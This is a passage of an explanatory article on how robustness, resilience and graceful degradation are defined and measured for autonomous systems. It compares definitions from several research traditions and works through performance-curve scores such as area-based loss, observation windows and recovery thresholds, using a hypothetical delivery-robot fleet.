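# Robustness, resilience and graceful degradation in autonomous systems: measuring loss and recovery

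## What robustness, resilience and graceful degradation mean

Robustness, resilience and graceful degradation describe how a system behaves when something goes wrong. In everyday engineering use, a robust system keeps working despite the problem, a resilient one recovers afterwards, and a gracefully degrading one loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Engineers apply these words to bridges, power grids and computer networks, and also to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their actions without a person steering each one, such as driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and software agents. Ecologists, psychologists and safety researchers use some of the same words with other meanings, and engineers do not agree on the definitions either.

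In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot with six wheels, each with its own motor, normally delivers ten parcels an hour around a university campus. At two in the afternoon, one motor burns out. The dead wheel drags, the robot pulls to one side, and for the next half hour it delivers parcels at a rate of six an hour. Its control software then finds a better way to share the work among the five good motors, and the rate rises to nine, where it stays until a mechanic replaces the motor in the evening.

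The robot kept 60 per cent of its function, delivering six parcels out of ten. It took half an hour to recover to 90 per cent and the rest of the day to reach 100. Keeping more function does not guarantee a faster recovery, or the reverse. For example, a robot that stops completely may be back at full speed after a two-minute restart. A third consideration is how much function a worse fault would have removed. If two dead motors reduce the rate to four parcels and three reduce it to two, the loss grows in step with the damage. But if a robot with two dead motors can no longer climb a kerb, it delivers nothing, and this could not have been predicted from the afternoon with one dead motor.

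In standard terms, the motor failure is a disruption, meaning any event that can reduce function. Parcels per hour is the performance measure, the quantity someone has chosen to represent function. They could instead have chosen speed or the share of parcels that arrive undamaged. A plot of the performance measure against time is a performance curve. The baseline is what the curve would have been without the disruption, here ten parcels an hour. The acceptable level is the lowest performance at which the robot is still useful to its operator. This might be five parcels an hour, if a bicycle courier is cheaper below that rate.

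In *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023) collected 91 definitions of terms for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. They found that authors give different names to the stretches of a performance curve but largely agree on their order and on where each begins and ends. There is no such agreement on the word "resilience" itself, and one review that they cite compared 251 definitions of it.

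### Keeping function and restoring it

Robustness commonly refers to what a system retains during a disruption, and resilience to its recovery afterward. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, call recovery alone the narrow sense of resilience and note that this matches the dictionary definition.

They themselves prefer a broad sense, in which resilience is the ability to maintain and restore service, and robustness is one of its four parts. Their scheme uses two thresholds, an intended level and a minimum level. A robust system holds the intended level without changing its behaviour or configuration, and an adaptable one holds it by changing them. A survivable system drops below the intended level, stays above the minimum and climbs back. A recoverable system climbs back from below the minimum. If the operator of the delivery robot intends eight parcels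 an hour and needs at least five, the robot was not robust that afternoon, but it was survivable, because it fell to six and returned to nine. Infrastructure researchers have similar schemes with different parts; Mentges and colleagues describe one from earthquake engineering that consists of robustness, redundancy, resourcefulness and rapidity.

Safety researchers separate the phases even less clearly. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex* (2018) quotes Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, who defines resilience as an ability to adjust "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances". A robot that slows down because it notices an overheating motor is resilient in this sense before anything has broken, but its performance curve shows the slowdown as a small loss with no apparent cause.

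Researchers in Organic Computing, a field that builds technical systems able to organise and adapt themselves, use "robustness" to cover recovery as well. *Quantitative Robustness* (Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness as the ability to recover from disturbances and attacks, and includes both the loss of performance and its recovery. It separates "passive robustness", measured by how steeply performance falls and how low it gets, from "active robustness", measured by how steeply performance rises once recovery mechanisms start. Much of this field's work on resilience therefore appears under the name "robustness".

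### Expected and unexpected disturbances

*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on groups of cooperating robots, distinguishes robustness from resilience by the kind of disturbance involved. It defines robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions without any structural change in the group. This covers disturbances that the designers have modelled and bounded, such as sensor noise with a known spread. Resilience is the group's ability to withstand or overcome shocks that nobody modelled, by reconfiguring, adapting or growing. Robust methods are meant to keep a function efficient, while resilient methods are meant to preserve the function itself, or at least shorten the time it is lost.

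Suppose ten robots are searching a building. Their radios lose a predictable share of messages, and a protocol copes by repeating each message. Then a steel fire door closes and cuts the team in two. If two robots stop searching and park themselves as radio relays, Prorok and colleagues would call this reorganisation resilience.

Their case for keeping the words apart draws on the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators, who argue that any attempt to maximise robustness creates fragility somewhere else. The clearest example is a linear feedback loop, in which a controller measures an error and corrects it. A design that reduces the error in one range of frequencies increases it in another. For large networks, the argument rests on examples such as the internet, which keeps working through random component failures but is vulnerable to targeted attacks. The feedback result explains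 why a system that scores well against rehearsed faults may still handle unexpected ones badly, though it isn't a proof about robot teams.

This division is hard to apply by measuring performance, because whether a disturbance counts as unmodelled depends on what the designers wrote down, which an outside observer cannot see. If the delivery robot has a stored routine for driving on five wheels, its response to the dead motor is robust. If its software worked out the new way of driving on the spot, the response is closer to resilience, yet the two performance curves could be identical. Once an engineer adds the fault to the model, handling its next occurrence becomes a matter of robustness. Prorok and colleagues do not apply the division strictly. Their list of ways to achieve resilience includes methods fixed entirely in advance, such as spare capacity and redundancy, and they concede in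 a footnote that these are reminiscent of robustness. They name the measurement of resilience as their first open problem, and want measures that cover changes in behaviour, the time to reach a new steady state and the performance in that state.

### Speed of return and distance from collapse

Holling (1973) introduced the contrast between efficient function and continued existence in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* to separate two properties that ecologists had lumped together. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still persist with the same relationships among its populations.

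Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare between outbreaks. Each outbreak destroyed mature balsam fir, which made room for the spruce and birch that the fir would otherwise have crowded out. The fir then grew back. The forest was far from constant, but it persisted, and Holling argued that it persisted because of the fluctuations.

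Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, kept the distinction but changed the labels. Engineering resilience meant resistance to disturbance and speed of return to a single equilibrium. Ecological resilience meant the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure and the processes that control it change. He compared the system to a ball in a valley, where engineering resilience concerns how quickly the ball rolls back after a nudge, and ecological resilience concerns how hard a push is needed to send it over the ridge into the next valley.

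A system can become steadier and less resilient at the same time, as Holling's grassland example shows. In eastern and southern Africa, herds of wild grazers used to graze the grass heavily and move on. These short periods of heavy grazing held back the productive grasses, which animals prefer but drought kills, and allowed deep-rooted, drought-resistant species to grow. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output rose and became more even, but the drought-resistant grasses dwindled, and woody shrubs could then take over after a drought that the grassland would once have survived.

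Return time is a sensible measure for a system with only one stable state, as Holling grants. If a system has several, quick returns from small disturbances don't show how close it is to the boundary with another state. Holling also claimed that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience. He supported this with case histories and a comparison of three groups of animals, in which the range of body temperatures they can survive narrows from about 40 degrees to 30 to 20 as their exposure to temperature swings falls. That is thin support for "inevitably", and he admitted that warm-blooded animals, which have the narrowest range, have done very well. The point about several stable states also applies to machines, such as a delivery robot that is stable both on its wheels and on its side.

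### Surprise and brittleness

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has studied how people in emergency rooms, space mission control and web companies cope with events for which they had no plan. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted the uses of the word into four groups:

- **Rebound**: a return to equilibrium after a trauma.
- **Robustness**: here simply a synonym for resilience, in the sense of absorbing a wider range of disruptions.
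- **Graceful extensibility**: the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's limits.
- **Sustained adaptability**: a network's lasting capacity to keep adapting as conditions change.

For the company that runs the delivery robots, a mechanic's van provides rebound and a better-sealed motor provides robustness. A dispatcher provides graceful extensibility by sending the robots through a service tunnel when snow closes the footpaths and putting the medical parcels first. Sustained adaptability means still being able to improvise like that in five years, with different robots and customers. Spending on one of these may weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

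Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, contrasts graceful extensibility with brittleness. He describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. He proposes watching for saturation, the point at which current demands have used up the system's room for manoeuvre. Saturation may not show on a performance curve. The delivery robot on five motors seems healthy at nine parcels an hour, but if each motor is running at its heat limit, a steep hill will make the robot fail.

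Woods's evidence consists mainly of case studies of organisations, and in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) he calls the skill of catching breakdowns that the plan doesn't cover "a fundamentally human capability". So it is not obvious that a lone robot can have graceful extensibility, though a fleet with dispatchers and mechanics can.

Graceful degradation sounds similar and means something more modest. It concerns how function shrinks as damage grows, and a system may shrink gracefully without bringing in any new resource. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines it as the ability to move to desirable states when damaged. A stricter version comes from Andersson, Grassi and colleagues (2020), in *A conceptual framework for resilience*, who write about software-intensive systems and treat resilience as the umbrella term. They begin with nested sets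 of acceptable states, from full service down to the bare minimum. Outside these lies a "survival space", where service is unacceptable but a way back exists, and a "dead space", from which there is none. Then they fix a list of possible changes, such as faults or surges in demand:

- A system is robust at a given level of service if no change on the list can push it out of that level.
- It is gracefully degradable if a change can push it to a lower level but never below the minimum.
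- It is recoverable if a change can push it into the survival space but never into the dead space.

By this definition, graceful degradation depends on whether performance stays at or above a threshold, here five parcels an hour. A robot that drops from ten parcels an hour to five at the slightest fault, but never lower, degrades gracefully. A robot that loses one parcel an hour for each step in severity does not, if the list includes a fault severe enough to take it below five. Someone concerned about sudden drops would rank the second robot higher. Andersson and colleagues also warn against treating robustness as the best of the three properties, because the ranking holds only when systems are compared on the same list of changes. A recoverable system that copes with a hundred kinds of fault may be preferable to a robust one that copes with three.

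They also argue that a stricter requirement can make an unchanged system no longer robust, while a gracefully degradable system remains gracefully degradable. The second claim seems too generous. If the operator raises the minimum from five parcels an hour to seven, a robot that falls to six under a motor fault is outside the acceptable range, however gently its performance declined.

### Reliability, fault tolerance and antifragility

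Reliability is the probability that a system keeps performing its intended function for a stated period. Wang and colleagues point out that neither reliability nor resilience implies the other. A robot whose motors fail once in ten years is reliable even if a failure strands it. One that loses a motor every week but drives on a minute later is resilient but unreliable.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering correct service after a component fails. It often relies on redundancy, as when three computers vote and the two working ones outvote the broken one. It is narrower than robustness, which also covers conditions that are not component faults, such as heavy rain or a blocked road.

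Antifragility, a word that the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised in 2012, means gaining from shocks. An antifragile robot would deliver eleven parcels an hour after its motor failure, having learned a better way to drive. Some authors include a milder form of this in resilience; Mentges and colleagues cite several who define a system's adaptive capacity as its ability to learn from one disruption and do better in the next.

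### How the definition changes the measurement

Suppose two delivery robots suffer the same motor fault at the start of an eight-hour shift. Robot A falls from ten parcels an hour to eight and stays there. Robot B falls from ten to two, then returns to ten parcels an hour after ten minutes. The acceptable level is still five parcels an hour.

| Usage | What a tester has to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
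| Robustness as function kept | Lowest rate during the disruption | A is ahead, 80 per cent to 20 |
| Resilience as restoration | Time until the rate is back at ten | B is ahead; A never returns |
| Robustness in the sense of Kantert and colleagues | Depth and duration of the loss together | B is ahead, with about 1 parcel lost against 16 |
| Classes of Andersson and colleagues | Whether the rate leaves the acceptable range | A stays inside; B leaves it and recovers |
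| Ecological resilience of Holling | How severe a fault has to be before the robot stops for good | Unknown |
| Resilience in the sense of Prorok and colleagues | Whether the designers had modelled the fault, and whether the system reorganised | Unknown |
| Graceful extensibility of Woods | How much capacity remains for the next surprise | Unknown |

The first four rows need only the two curves and a choice of thresholds, and they give different winners. The last three can't be judged from the curves. A tester would have to make the fault worse until something fails, read the design documents, or introduce a fault that nobody had prepared the robots for.

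From here on, robustness means how much function a system keeps while a disruption lasts, and resilience means how fully and how fast it restores function afterwards. Graceful degradation means loss that grows gradually with the severity of the disruption, so a claim about it needs results at several severities. What Kantert and colleagues call passive robustness is robustness here, and what they call active robustness is resilience. The main advantage of separating the terms by phase is that anyone with the performance curve and a baseline can check the numbers without knowing what the designers expected. However, a system may score well on both robustness and resilience while it is close to a collapse that no one has yet triggered, and even a sound score applies only to the machine, fault and campus tested.

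## Scoring loss and recovery from a performance curve

The most common way to score a performance curve is to measure an area. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced this method for earthquakes in 2003, when they plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure against time. The line stands at 100 per cent before an earthquake, drops when it strikes and rises as repairs proceed. They defined the "loss of resilience" as the area between the line and the 100 per cent mark. If the drop is sudden and the recovery roughly straight, this area is a triangle, so later researchers named the approach the resilience triangle. The shape became a trapezoid when they allowed for a collapse that spreads over time and a delay before repairs start.

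*Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications with curves of this kind, on power, water, transport, hospitals and computer networks. These publications most often summarized a curve by an area. Nearly all the curves came from models. The measured ones came mostly from past disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, because researchers can't cut off a city's electricity as a test. Testers can measure a robot's curve by disrupting the robot on purpose.

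Kantert and colleagues proposed essentially the same area in 2017 for self-organising computer systems. The earlier work they discuss comes from computing and control, not earthquake engineering, so the idea seems to have reached autonomous systems separately. They wanted a measure that an outside observer could calculate without access to a system's internal states. The calculation is the same whether performance is measured as a car's speed, a computer's throughput or a network's transfer rate.

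### The quantities and their formulas

Suppose a fleet of robots normally delivers 100 parcels an hour. In case A, a fault cuts the rate to 40, and it climbs back to 100 in a straight line over two hours. In case B, a fault cuts the rate to 90, where it stays for six hours before jumping back to 100. The operator's minimum acceptable level is 80 parcels an hour.

Let P(t) be the performance at time t and P₀(t) the baseline, which is always 100 here. Performance starts to fall at t₁, reaches its lowest level at t₂, starts to rise at t₃ and finishes recovering at t₄. The accumulated loss and the ratio of areas also depend on the observation window, the period over which the tester adds up performance. In the table, this window is the ten hours after the fault.

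| Quantity | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | P₀ − P(t₂) | 60 parcels an hour | 10 parcels an hour |
| Residual performance | P(t₂) / P₀ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Speed of the drop | [P(t₁) − P(t₂)] / (t₂ − t₁) | Instant | Instant |
| Recovery time | t₄ − t₁ | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Recovery rate | [P(t₄) − P(t₃)] / (t₄ − t₃) | 30 parcels an hour, per hour | Instant |
| Accumulated loss | ∫ [P₀(t) − P(t)] dt | 60 parcels | 60 parcels |
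| Ratio of areas | ∫ P(t) dt / ∫ P₀(t) dt | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Time below the acceptable level | Total time with P(t) < 80 | 80 minutes | None |

The accumulated loss is 60 parcels in both cases. In case A it is the area of a triangle, half of 60 times 2, and in case B it is the area of a rectangle, 10 times 6. The fleet therefore delivers 940 parcels in ten hours instead of 1,000.

Several of these formulas depend on when measurement starts. Some authors in Poulin and Kane's review measure recovery time from the first drop, and others from the lowest point. Some measure the recovery rate from the end of the drop, and others from the moment recovery begins. In case B, the recovery rate is 10 parcels over six hours, or about 1.7 per hour, if measurement starts when the drop ends. If it starts when performance begins to rise, the recovery is instant. Authors also use "rapidity" for durations,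 recovery rates and even the speed of the drop.

If measurement starts only when deliveries first fall, the score also omits how long each fleet maintained its performance after the disruption. Suppose both fleets lose their map server, and one continues at full speed for an hour using stored maps. Poulin and Kane call this interval between exposure and loss the resistive duration. To capture it, they recommend a measurement window that opens before the disruption.

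A slow decline in performance isn't necessarily proportionate to the fault, though some authors associate the speed of the drop with graceful degradation. If a fleet's chargers fail, its robots stop one by one over an afternoon until it delivers nothing, so a single fault causes a total loss even though the decline is gradual. Only curves from faults of several severities can show whether the fleet degrades gracefully.

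### Scoring the period of the disruption separately

Kantert and colleagues split the curve where the disturbance ends. Their example of passive robustness is a tower that stays bent for as long as the wind blows. Active robustness requires a control mechanism that counteracts the loss while the disturbance lasts. In their model, the mechanism starts when performance falls below the acceptable level, so the curve falls less than it otherwise would and then rises.

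They define two ratios. The robustness during attack, Rₐ, is the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the baseline, from the start of the disturbance to its end. The long-term robustness, Rₗ, is the same ratio from the end of the disturbance until performance is back at its target. They also sort systems into four types:

| Type | While the disturbance lasts | After it ends | Name |
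|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Recovers to the acceptable level or better | Returns to the target | Strongly robust |
| 1b | Recovers to the acceptable level or better | Stays where it is | Weakly robust |
| 2a | Stays low | Returns to its earlier level | Partially robust |
| 2b | Stays low | Stays low | Not robust |

To use this scheme, a tester needs to know how long the disturbance lasted as well as how performance changed. Suppose a broken radio mast caused case A and stayed broken for three hours. The fleet was back at full speed after two hours, so it had adapted to working without the mast. It is strongly robust, with an Rₐ of 0.80 and no long-term loss. Now suppose an engineer fixed the mast after ten minutes and the fleet took the rest of the two hours to recover. The performance curve is identical, but the fleet is only partially robust. Its Rₐ is 0.43, because it was delivering between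 40 and 45 parcels an hour when the disturbance ended, and its Rₗ is 0.73. The lower score is fair because an engineer solved the problem rather than the software.

Case B fits less well. The fleet never falls below 80, so a control mechanism of this kind would never start. If the mast was broken for all six hours, the fleet stayed above the acceptable level throughout the disturbance but did not recover during it.

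The verbal definition of accumulated loss, which Kantert and colleagues call utility degradation, also differs from their formula. The verbal definition includes only the time when performance is at or below the acceptable level, while the formula covers the whole disturbance. If the mast is broken for six hours in both cases, the formula gives a loss of 60 parcels for each, but the verbal definition gives about 53 for case A and none for case B. Anyone comparing two published values of this measure has to check which definition was used for each.

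Kantert and colleagues say a comparison must take into account the strength of the disturbance, z, as well as the size and duration of the drop. They add that strength is often hard to quantify and may have to be estimated. Neither ratio includes z, so two fleets with an Rₐ of 0.80 are equally robust only if they faced the same disturbance. The ratio during attack also combines function kept with function restored, since a fleet can reach 0.80 by falling to 80 and staying there, or by falling much further and recovering.

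### Different curves with the same area

A hospital that needs at least 80 parcels an hour would fall short for 80 minutes in case A and would hardly be affected in case B. A warehouse that only counts the day's total would see no difference, so accumulated loss is the right score for it. For the hospital, the depth of the drop and the time below the acceptable level matter more, and neither can be calculated from the accumulated loss of 60 parcels.

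This is a known problem with areas, and Bruneau himself, writing later with Andrei Reinhorn, warned that single measures "should be used with care". In the only direct comparison of summary measures that Poulin and Kane found, Nieves-Melendez and De La Garza scored a simulated traffic system by its area and by whether it stayed within a threshold, and the two scores led to different recommendations.

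An area also weights every unit of loss equally, whenever it occurs. Some authors have questioned this, and a few multiply the curve by a weight that shrinks with time to favour early restoration. If a parcel lost after the second hour matters half as much as one lost before it, the loss in case B falls from 60 to 40, while case A stays at 60. A shrinking weight would be sensible after an earthquake, when survival depends on the first hours. For a fleet carrying frozen food, a growing weight would make more sense.

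### The observation window

The ratio of areas depends on the length of time over which the tester calculates it, not only on the fleet. The table below adds a case C, in which the rate drops to 90 and never returns to 100.

| Window after the fault | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 hours | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 week | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

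B scores higher than A over any window shorter than six hours, and the two score the same over any longer window. Over a week, both scores are close to 1. The score of any system that recovers fully approaches 1 as the window gets longer, so a score of 0.99 means very little unless the window is also reported.

Poulin and Kane describe four ways authors choose the end of the window. Some use the average recovery time, which cuts off the slowest recoveries. Others use the longest recovery time, which does not exist if any system fails to recover. A third option is a deadline that matters to users, such as how long a region's reserves of fresh water last. The fourth is the whole life of the system, including every disruption expected in it. For a delivery fleet, a shift is a natural choice if the fault comes early enough to leave time for recovery.

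Many authors let the curve set the window, from the first drop to the end of the recovery. This makes comparisons worse. Case A scores 0.70 over its own two hours and case B scores 0.90 over its own six, although both fleets lost the same number of parcels. *Resilience analysis* (Sharma, Tabandeh and Gardoni, 2018) shows the opposite failure, in which different recoveries get the same score. It compares three recoveries that start at half of full function. One rises in a straight line over one unit of time, another in a straight line over two units, and the last along an S-shaped path over two units. Each scores 0.75 over its own duration. With a fixed window of two units, the fast recovery scores about 0.87 and the slow ones stay at 0.75. With a window of three units, the scores are 0.92 and 0.83. The scores change with the window although the systems do not, and the two slow recoveries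 remain tied throughout.

### The baseline

Changing the baseline can alter a score as much as changing the system. Kantert and colleagues allow three baselines: the target performance, the acceptable level, or a reference run of the same system without the disturbance. They expect their ratios to lie between 0 and 1, and to exceed 1 only in the unusual case where a disturbance makes a system abandon a poor routine and perform better than before. That holds if the baseline is the target. If the baseline is the acceptable level of 80, the fleet in case B scores 90 divided by 80, or 1.13, even though it performs slightly worse than usual.

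A fixed baseline also assumes that demand never changes. Both cases lose 60 parcels on a busy afternoon, but their losses differ if the fault strikes on a quiet evening, when customers order only 60 parcels an hour. In case B, the fleet can still deliver 90 an hour, so it loses nothing. In case A, it falls short for the first 40 minutes and loses about 7 parcels.

Demand may also respond to the disruption. If customers hear about the delays and stop ordering, the fleet meets a larger share of its orders without having repaired anything. Poulin and Kane cite a water system model by Pagano and colleagues that included evacuation. As people left, demand fell and short-term performance improved, but long-term recovery stagnated. Poulin and Kane advise analysts to assume that demand reacts to a disruption unless they have shown otherwise, although most of the publications in their review used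 a fixed baseline without defending it. For a robot in a laboratory, a reference run under identical conditions avoids much of this difficulty. Such a run is harder to obtain for a fleet on public streets, where conditions can't be repeated exactly.

Performance may rise above the baseline after a recovery, when a system works through its backlog. If the fleet in case A runs at 110 parcels an hour for the six hours after its recovery, it delivers the missing 60, and the integral of baseline minus performance comes to zero. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, counts only the deficits, so later gains can't cancel earlier losses and the loss stays at 60. That score is reasonable if the parcels are lunches, which are little use when late, but too high if they are books, which customers can usually wait for.

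### Systems that never recover

The fleets in cases B and C behave identically for the first six hours. After that, the accumulated loss in case C grows by 10 parcels an hour, reaching 240 after a day and 1,680 after a week. Because the fleet never recovers, the loss has no final value and the recovery time is undefined. If a tester averages recovery times over many runs but leaves out the runs with no recovery, the system will look better the more often it fails permanently.

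Kantert and colleagues deal with this by extending the window indefinitely. The long-term ratio then settles at the final level of performance divided by the baseline, which is 0.90 for case C. They warn that this value is not comparable with one from a system that recovers, because a recovering system would score 1 over an endless window. For example, a fleet that settles permanently at 70 parcels an hour has a long-term ratio of 0.70. The fleet in case A recovers fully, but it would also score 0.70 if the disturbance were instantaneous, because it averages 70 parcels an hour while climbing from 40 back to 100.

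It is safer to report the share of runs that recovered, the recovery times of those runs, and the level at which the others settled. Poulin and Kane suggest another option, which is to count a system as recovered once it reaches a threshold below full function. They give the example of a transit system whose recovery ended when ridership reached 95 per cent of its normal daily level. With that threshold, a fleet that settles at 96 parcels an hour has a recovery time, but the fleet in case C still does not.

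### Describing the whole recovery

Sharma and colleagues argue that a single number can't in general replace a curve, so they borrow descriptions from statistics. A cumulative distribution shows how probability builds up to 1. They treat a recovery curve the same way, as a record of how a system's functionality builds up over time, and call it the cumulative resilience function, Q(t). Its slope, q(t), is the rate of recovery at each moment and corresponds to a probability density. The functionality that the system kept through the shock counts as a lump at time zero.

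A tester can then calculate the same summaries as for any distribution:

- **Centre**: ρ = ∫ t q(t) dt / ∫ q(t) dt, the average time at which function was available again.
- **Bandwidth**: χ, where χ² = ∫ (t − ρ)² q(t) dt / ∫ q(t) dt, which measures how widely the recovery spreads around its centre.
- **Skewness**: ψ = ∫ (t − ρ)³ q(t) dt / ∫ q(t) dt, which is positive if the recovery has a long tail of late progress.
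- **Quantiles**: the times at which performance reaches a given share of its final level, such as half or 95 per cent.

In case A, 40 per cent of the function is present at time zero and the other 60 per cent returns evenly over two hours, so the centre is at 36 minutes. In case B, 90 per cent is present at time zero and the other 10 per cent returns after six hours, so the centre is again at 36 minutes. For a full recovery from a sudden drop, with a constant baseline, the centre equals the accumulated loss divided by the baseline rate, here 60 parcels divided by 100 an hour, so it adds no information to the area.

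The bandwidth separates the cases, at about 40 minutes for A and 108 minutes for B, because the last tenth of B's function comes back so late. It also separates the slow recoveries in Sharma and colleagues' example, which had tied under every window. The straight recovery has a bandwidth of about 0.65 units of time and the S-shaped one about 0.59. With enough of these descriptions, a tester could in principle reconstruct the curve. Sharma and colleagues also define a measure of disparity between two recoveries, which runs from 0 for identical recoveries to 1 for recoveries that never make progress at the same time. It doesn't show which recovery is better.

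Poulin and Kane point out that the method assumes a sudden shock and a recovery that never reverses. Sharma and colleagues do model setbacks, such as an aftershock that damages a half-repaired bridge, but a setback makes the slope negative, and the method treats the slope as a probability density, which cannot be negative. The method can also hide a lasting loss, because its formulas divide by the final level. If a fleet drops to 90 and stays there, and the tester accepts 90 as the end of the recovery, the fleet has all of its final function at time zero. The centre and the bandwidth are then both zero, as they are for a fleet that never had a fault, so a report has to give the final level beside them.

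In *6G Resilience*, a white paper on the next generation of mobile networks, Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that two different recoveries can have the same area, and they adopt the cumulative function to address it. But they see a major shortcoming in the function. When part of a large network fails, its traffic often moves to other parts with little loss and almost no delay, and a method that describes recoveries is of little use when no recovery was needed. The same applies to a team of robots that can take over one another's deliveries.

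They suggest that searching for a single number may be misguided, and that engineers could instead report a set of indicators such as reliability, time to recovery, diversity and the ability to detect faults. Engineers could then measure some parts of resilience now and leave others open, such as how well a technical system learns from a disruption, which nobody has an established way to measure. The drawback is that a buyer who compares two fleets on five indicators may find that neither is better on all of them, although that is the correct conclusion for cases A and B.

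### Combining degree and time in one score

Buyers and regulators still ask for a single number, and there are many ways to calculate one. Some formulas add residual performance, recovery time and area, while others multiply them. Poulin and Kane found few attempts to justify the weights or the form. The form matters most at the extremes. If a formula multiplies by residual performance, a fleet that stops for two minutes and then recovers completely scores zero, the same as a fleet that never restarts.

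Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, propose a formula with two factors, as a first approach to measuring how a system responds to failure:

ρᵣ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_res / (t_mission − t_fail))

Here q describes how far the repaired system falls short of new. It is 0 for a system as good as new, positive for a worse one and negative for one that is better than before. The second factor compares the recovery time, t_res, with the mission time remaining when the failure happened. Instant and complete recovery scores 1. A system that hasn't recovered by the end of its mission scores 0, so the formula gives a definite value even to a system that never recovers.

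Suppose both fleets return as good as new and ten hours of the mission remain when the fault strikes. Case A scores 0.8 and case B scores 0.4. This reverses the ranking that the hospital would choose, because the formula does not include depth. A fleet that stopped altogether for two hours would also score 0.8. The scores also depend on the length of the mission, as the area depended on the observation window. With 100 hours left, they are 0.98 and 0.94. In the formula, q measures how likely the repaired system is to keep running without another failure, so a tester who uses parcels per hour instead is no longer measuring reliability. The formula suits a space probe, which has a fixed mission and may get only one chance to recover, better than a delivery service that runs every day.

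### Deciding when a system has recovered

All these scores assume that the end of a recovery can be identified. This is easy when the recovery is a straight line, but real delivery counts fluctuate. A fleet may reach 100 parcels an hour for five minutes and then drop back to 60.

Liu defines recovery as the earliest sustained return to a set share of the baseline. His study concerns people who receive advice from AI systems, but the rule would work for a robot. In a chess test, the advice got worse partway through, and he set the threshold at 90 per cent of each person's earlier performance. He presents this figure as descriptive because only ten trials followed the change. He excludes from the individual scores anyone who succeeded in fewer than 30 per cent of trials before the change, because dividing by a small baseline produces unstable ratios.

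The share chosen as the threshold for recovery can change the result. At 90 per cent, the fleet in case A recovers after 100 minutes, and the fleet in case B never needs to recover. At 95 per cent, A takes 110 minutes and B takes six hours. The tester should therefore choose the share, and how long the system has to hold it, before looking at the data. Engineers can also write a recovery deadline as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that a program can check. Minutes are the wrong unit for some systems. For household agents, for example, the number of extra actions needed to recover may be a better measure.

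Liu insists that a score is meaningful only when reported with the conditions that produced it. A value of 0.8, for example, must be accompanied by the function measured, the baseline, the challenge and the observation window. Liu also asks for data on how people responded to the advice, to help explain the result.

Testers often average the curves of many runs and then score the average, which can hide how far performance fell in each run. Suppose a fleet stops completely for one hour in each of two runs, one hour into the first and three hours into the second. The average curve gives the correct accumulated loss of 100 parcels, but it shows two dips to 50 parcels an hour, when each run had a single drop to zero. Poulin and Kane recommend scoring each run separately and then showing the distribution of scores.

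Marking the stages of each curve by hand is slow when there are hundreds of runs, and two analysts may mark the same curve differently. In case A, the ratio of areas over the recovery is 0.70 if one analyst ends the recovery at 100 parcels an hour, and 0.675 if another ends it at 95, treating the remaining gap as normal fluctuation. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained machine-learning models to mark the stages. Each model assigns every point to a stage, such as normal running, loss or recovery, and a program then calculates the scores from these labels.

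To train and test the models, they simulated 457 disruptions of wireless networks, keeping a fifth of the runs for testing. Each run lasted 200 seconds, and after 40 seconds one, two or three of the four access points or base stations failed for 20 or 40 seconds. They measured performance as the probability that a data packet arrives. They then applied the trained models, without further training, to 270 simulated runs of an airport in severe weather, where performance falls as the queue of aircraft grows.

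The best models labelled the stages with F1 scores between 74.3 and 99.4 per cent, depending on the stage. An F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The errors in the final resilience scores were smaller, averaging 0.35 to 0.82 per cent for the wireless networks and 1.65 to 9.56 per cent for the airport. The airport result is good for a system that the models had not been trained on, but an error of nearly 10 per cent could reverse the ranking of two similar fleets.

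Automatic marking makes the boundaries consistent, which is useful when several laboratories compare results, but they can still be wrong because the models reproduce whatever convention the training labels followed. In the wireless runs used for training, performance returned to its earlier level and stayed there, so Strzoda and colleagues merged the stage after recovery with normal running. Their scheme therefore has no stage for a fleet that settles at 90 parcels an hour, as in case C.

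## Calculating resilience from requirements and system models

All the scores in the previous section need a performance curve, which engineers get by disrupting the system or simulating a disruption. They can also start from a description of the system. If they know how often its parts fail, or how much force each motor can produce, they can calculate its average or worst-case performance before building it. If they write down exactly what the system has to do, a program can compare a recorded run with that requirement and grade how well the run met it, instead of only passing or failing it.

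### Expected output under random faults

Designers of fault-tolerant computers needed such a calculation in the 1970s. A machine with several processors can lose one and keep running more slowly, but classical reliability theory counts a machine as either working or failed. Beaudry (1978), in *Performance-Related Reliability Measures for Computing Systems*, gave each state a capacity, the useful work the machine does per hour in that state, and weighted the capacities by the time spent in each state.

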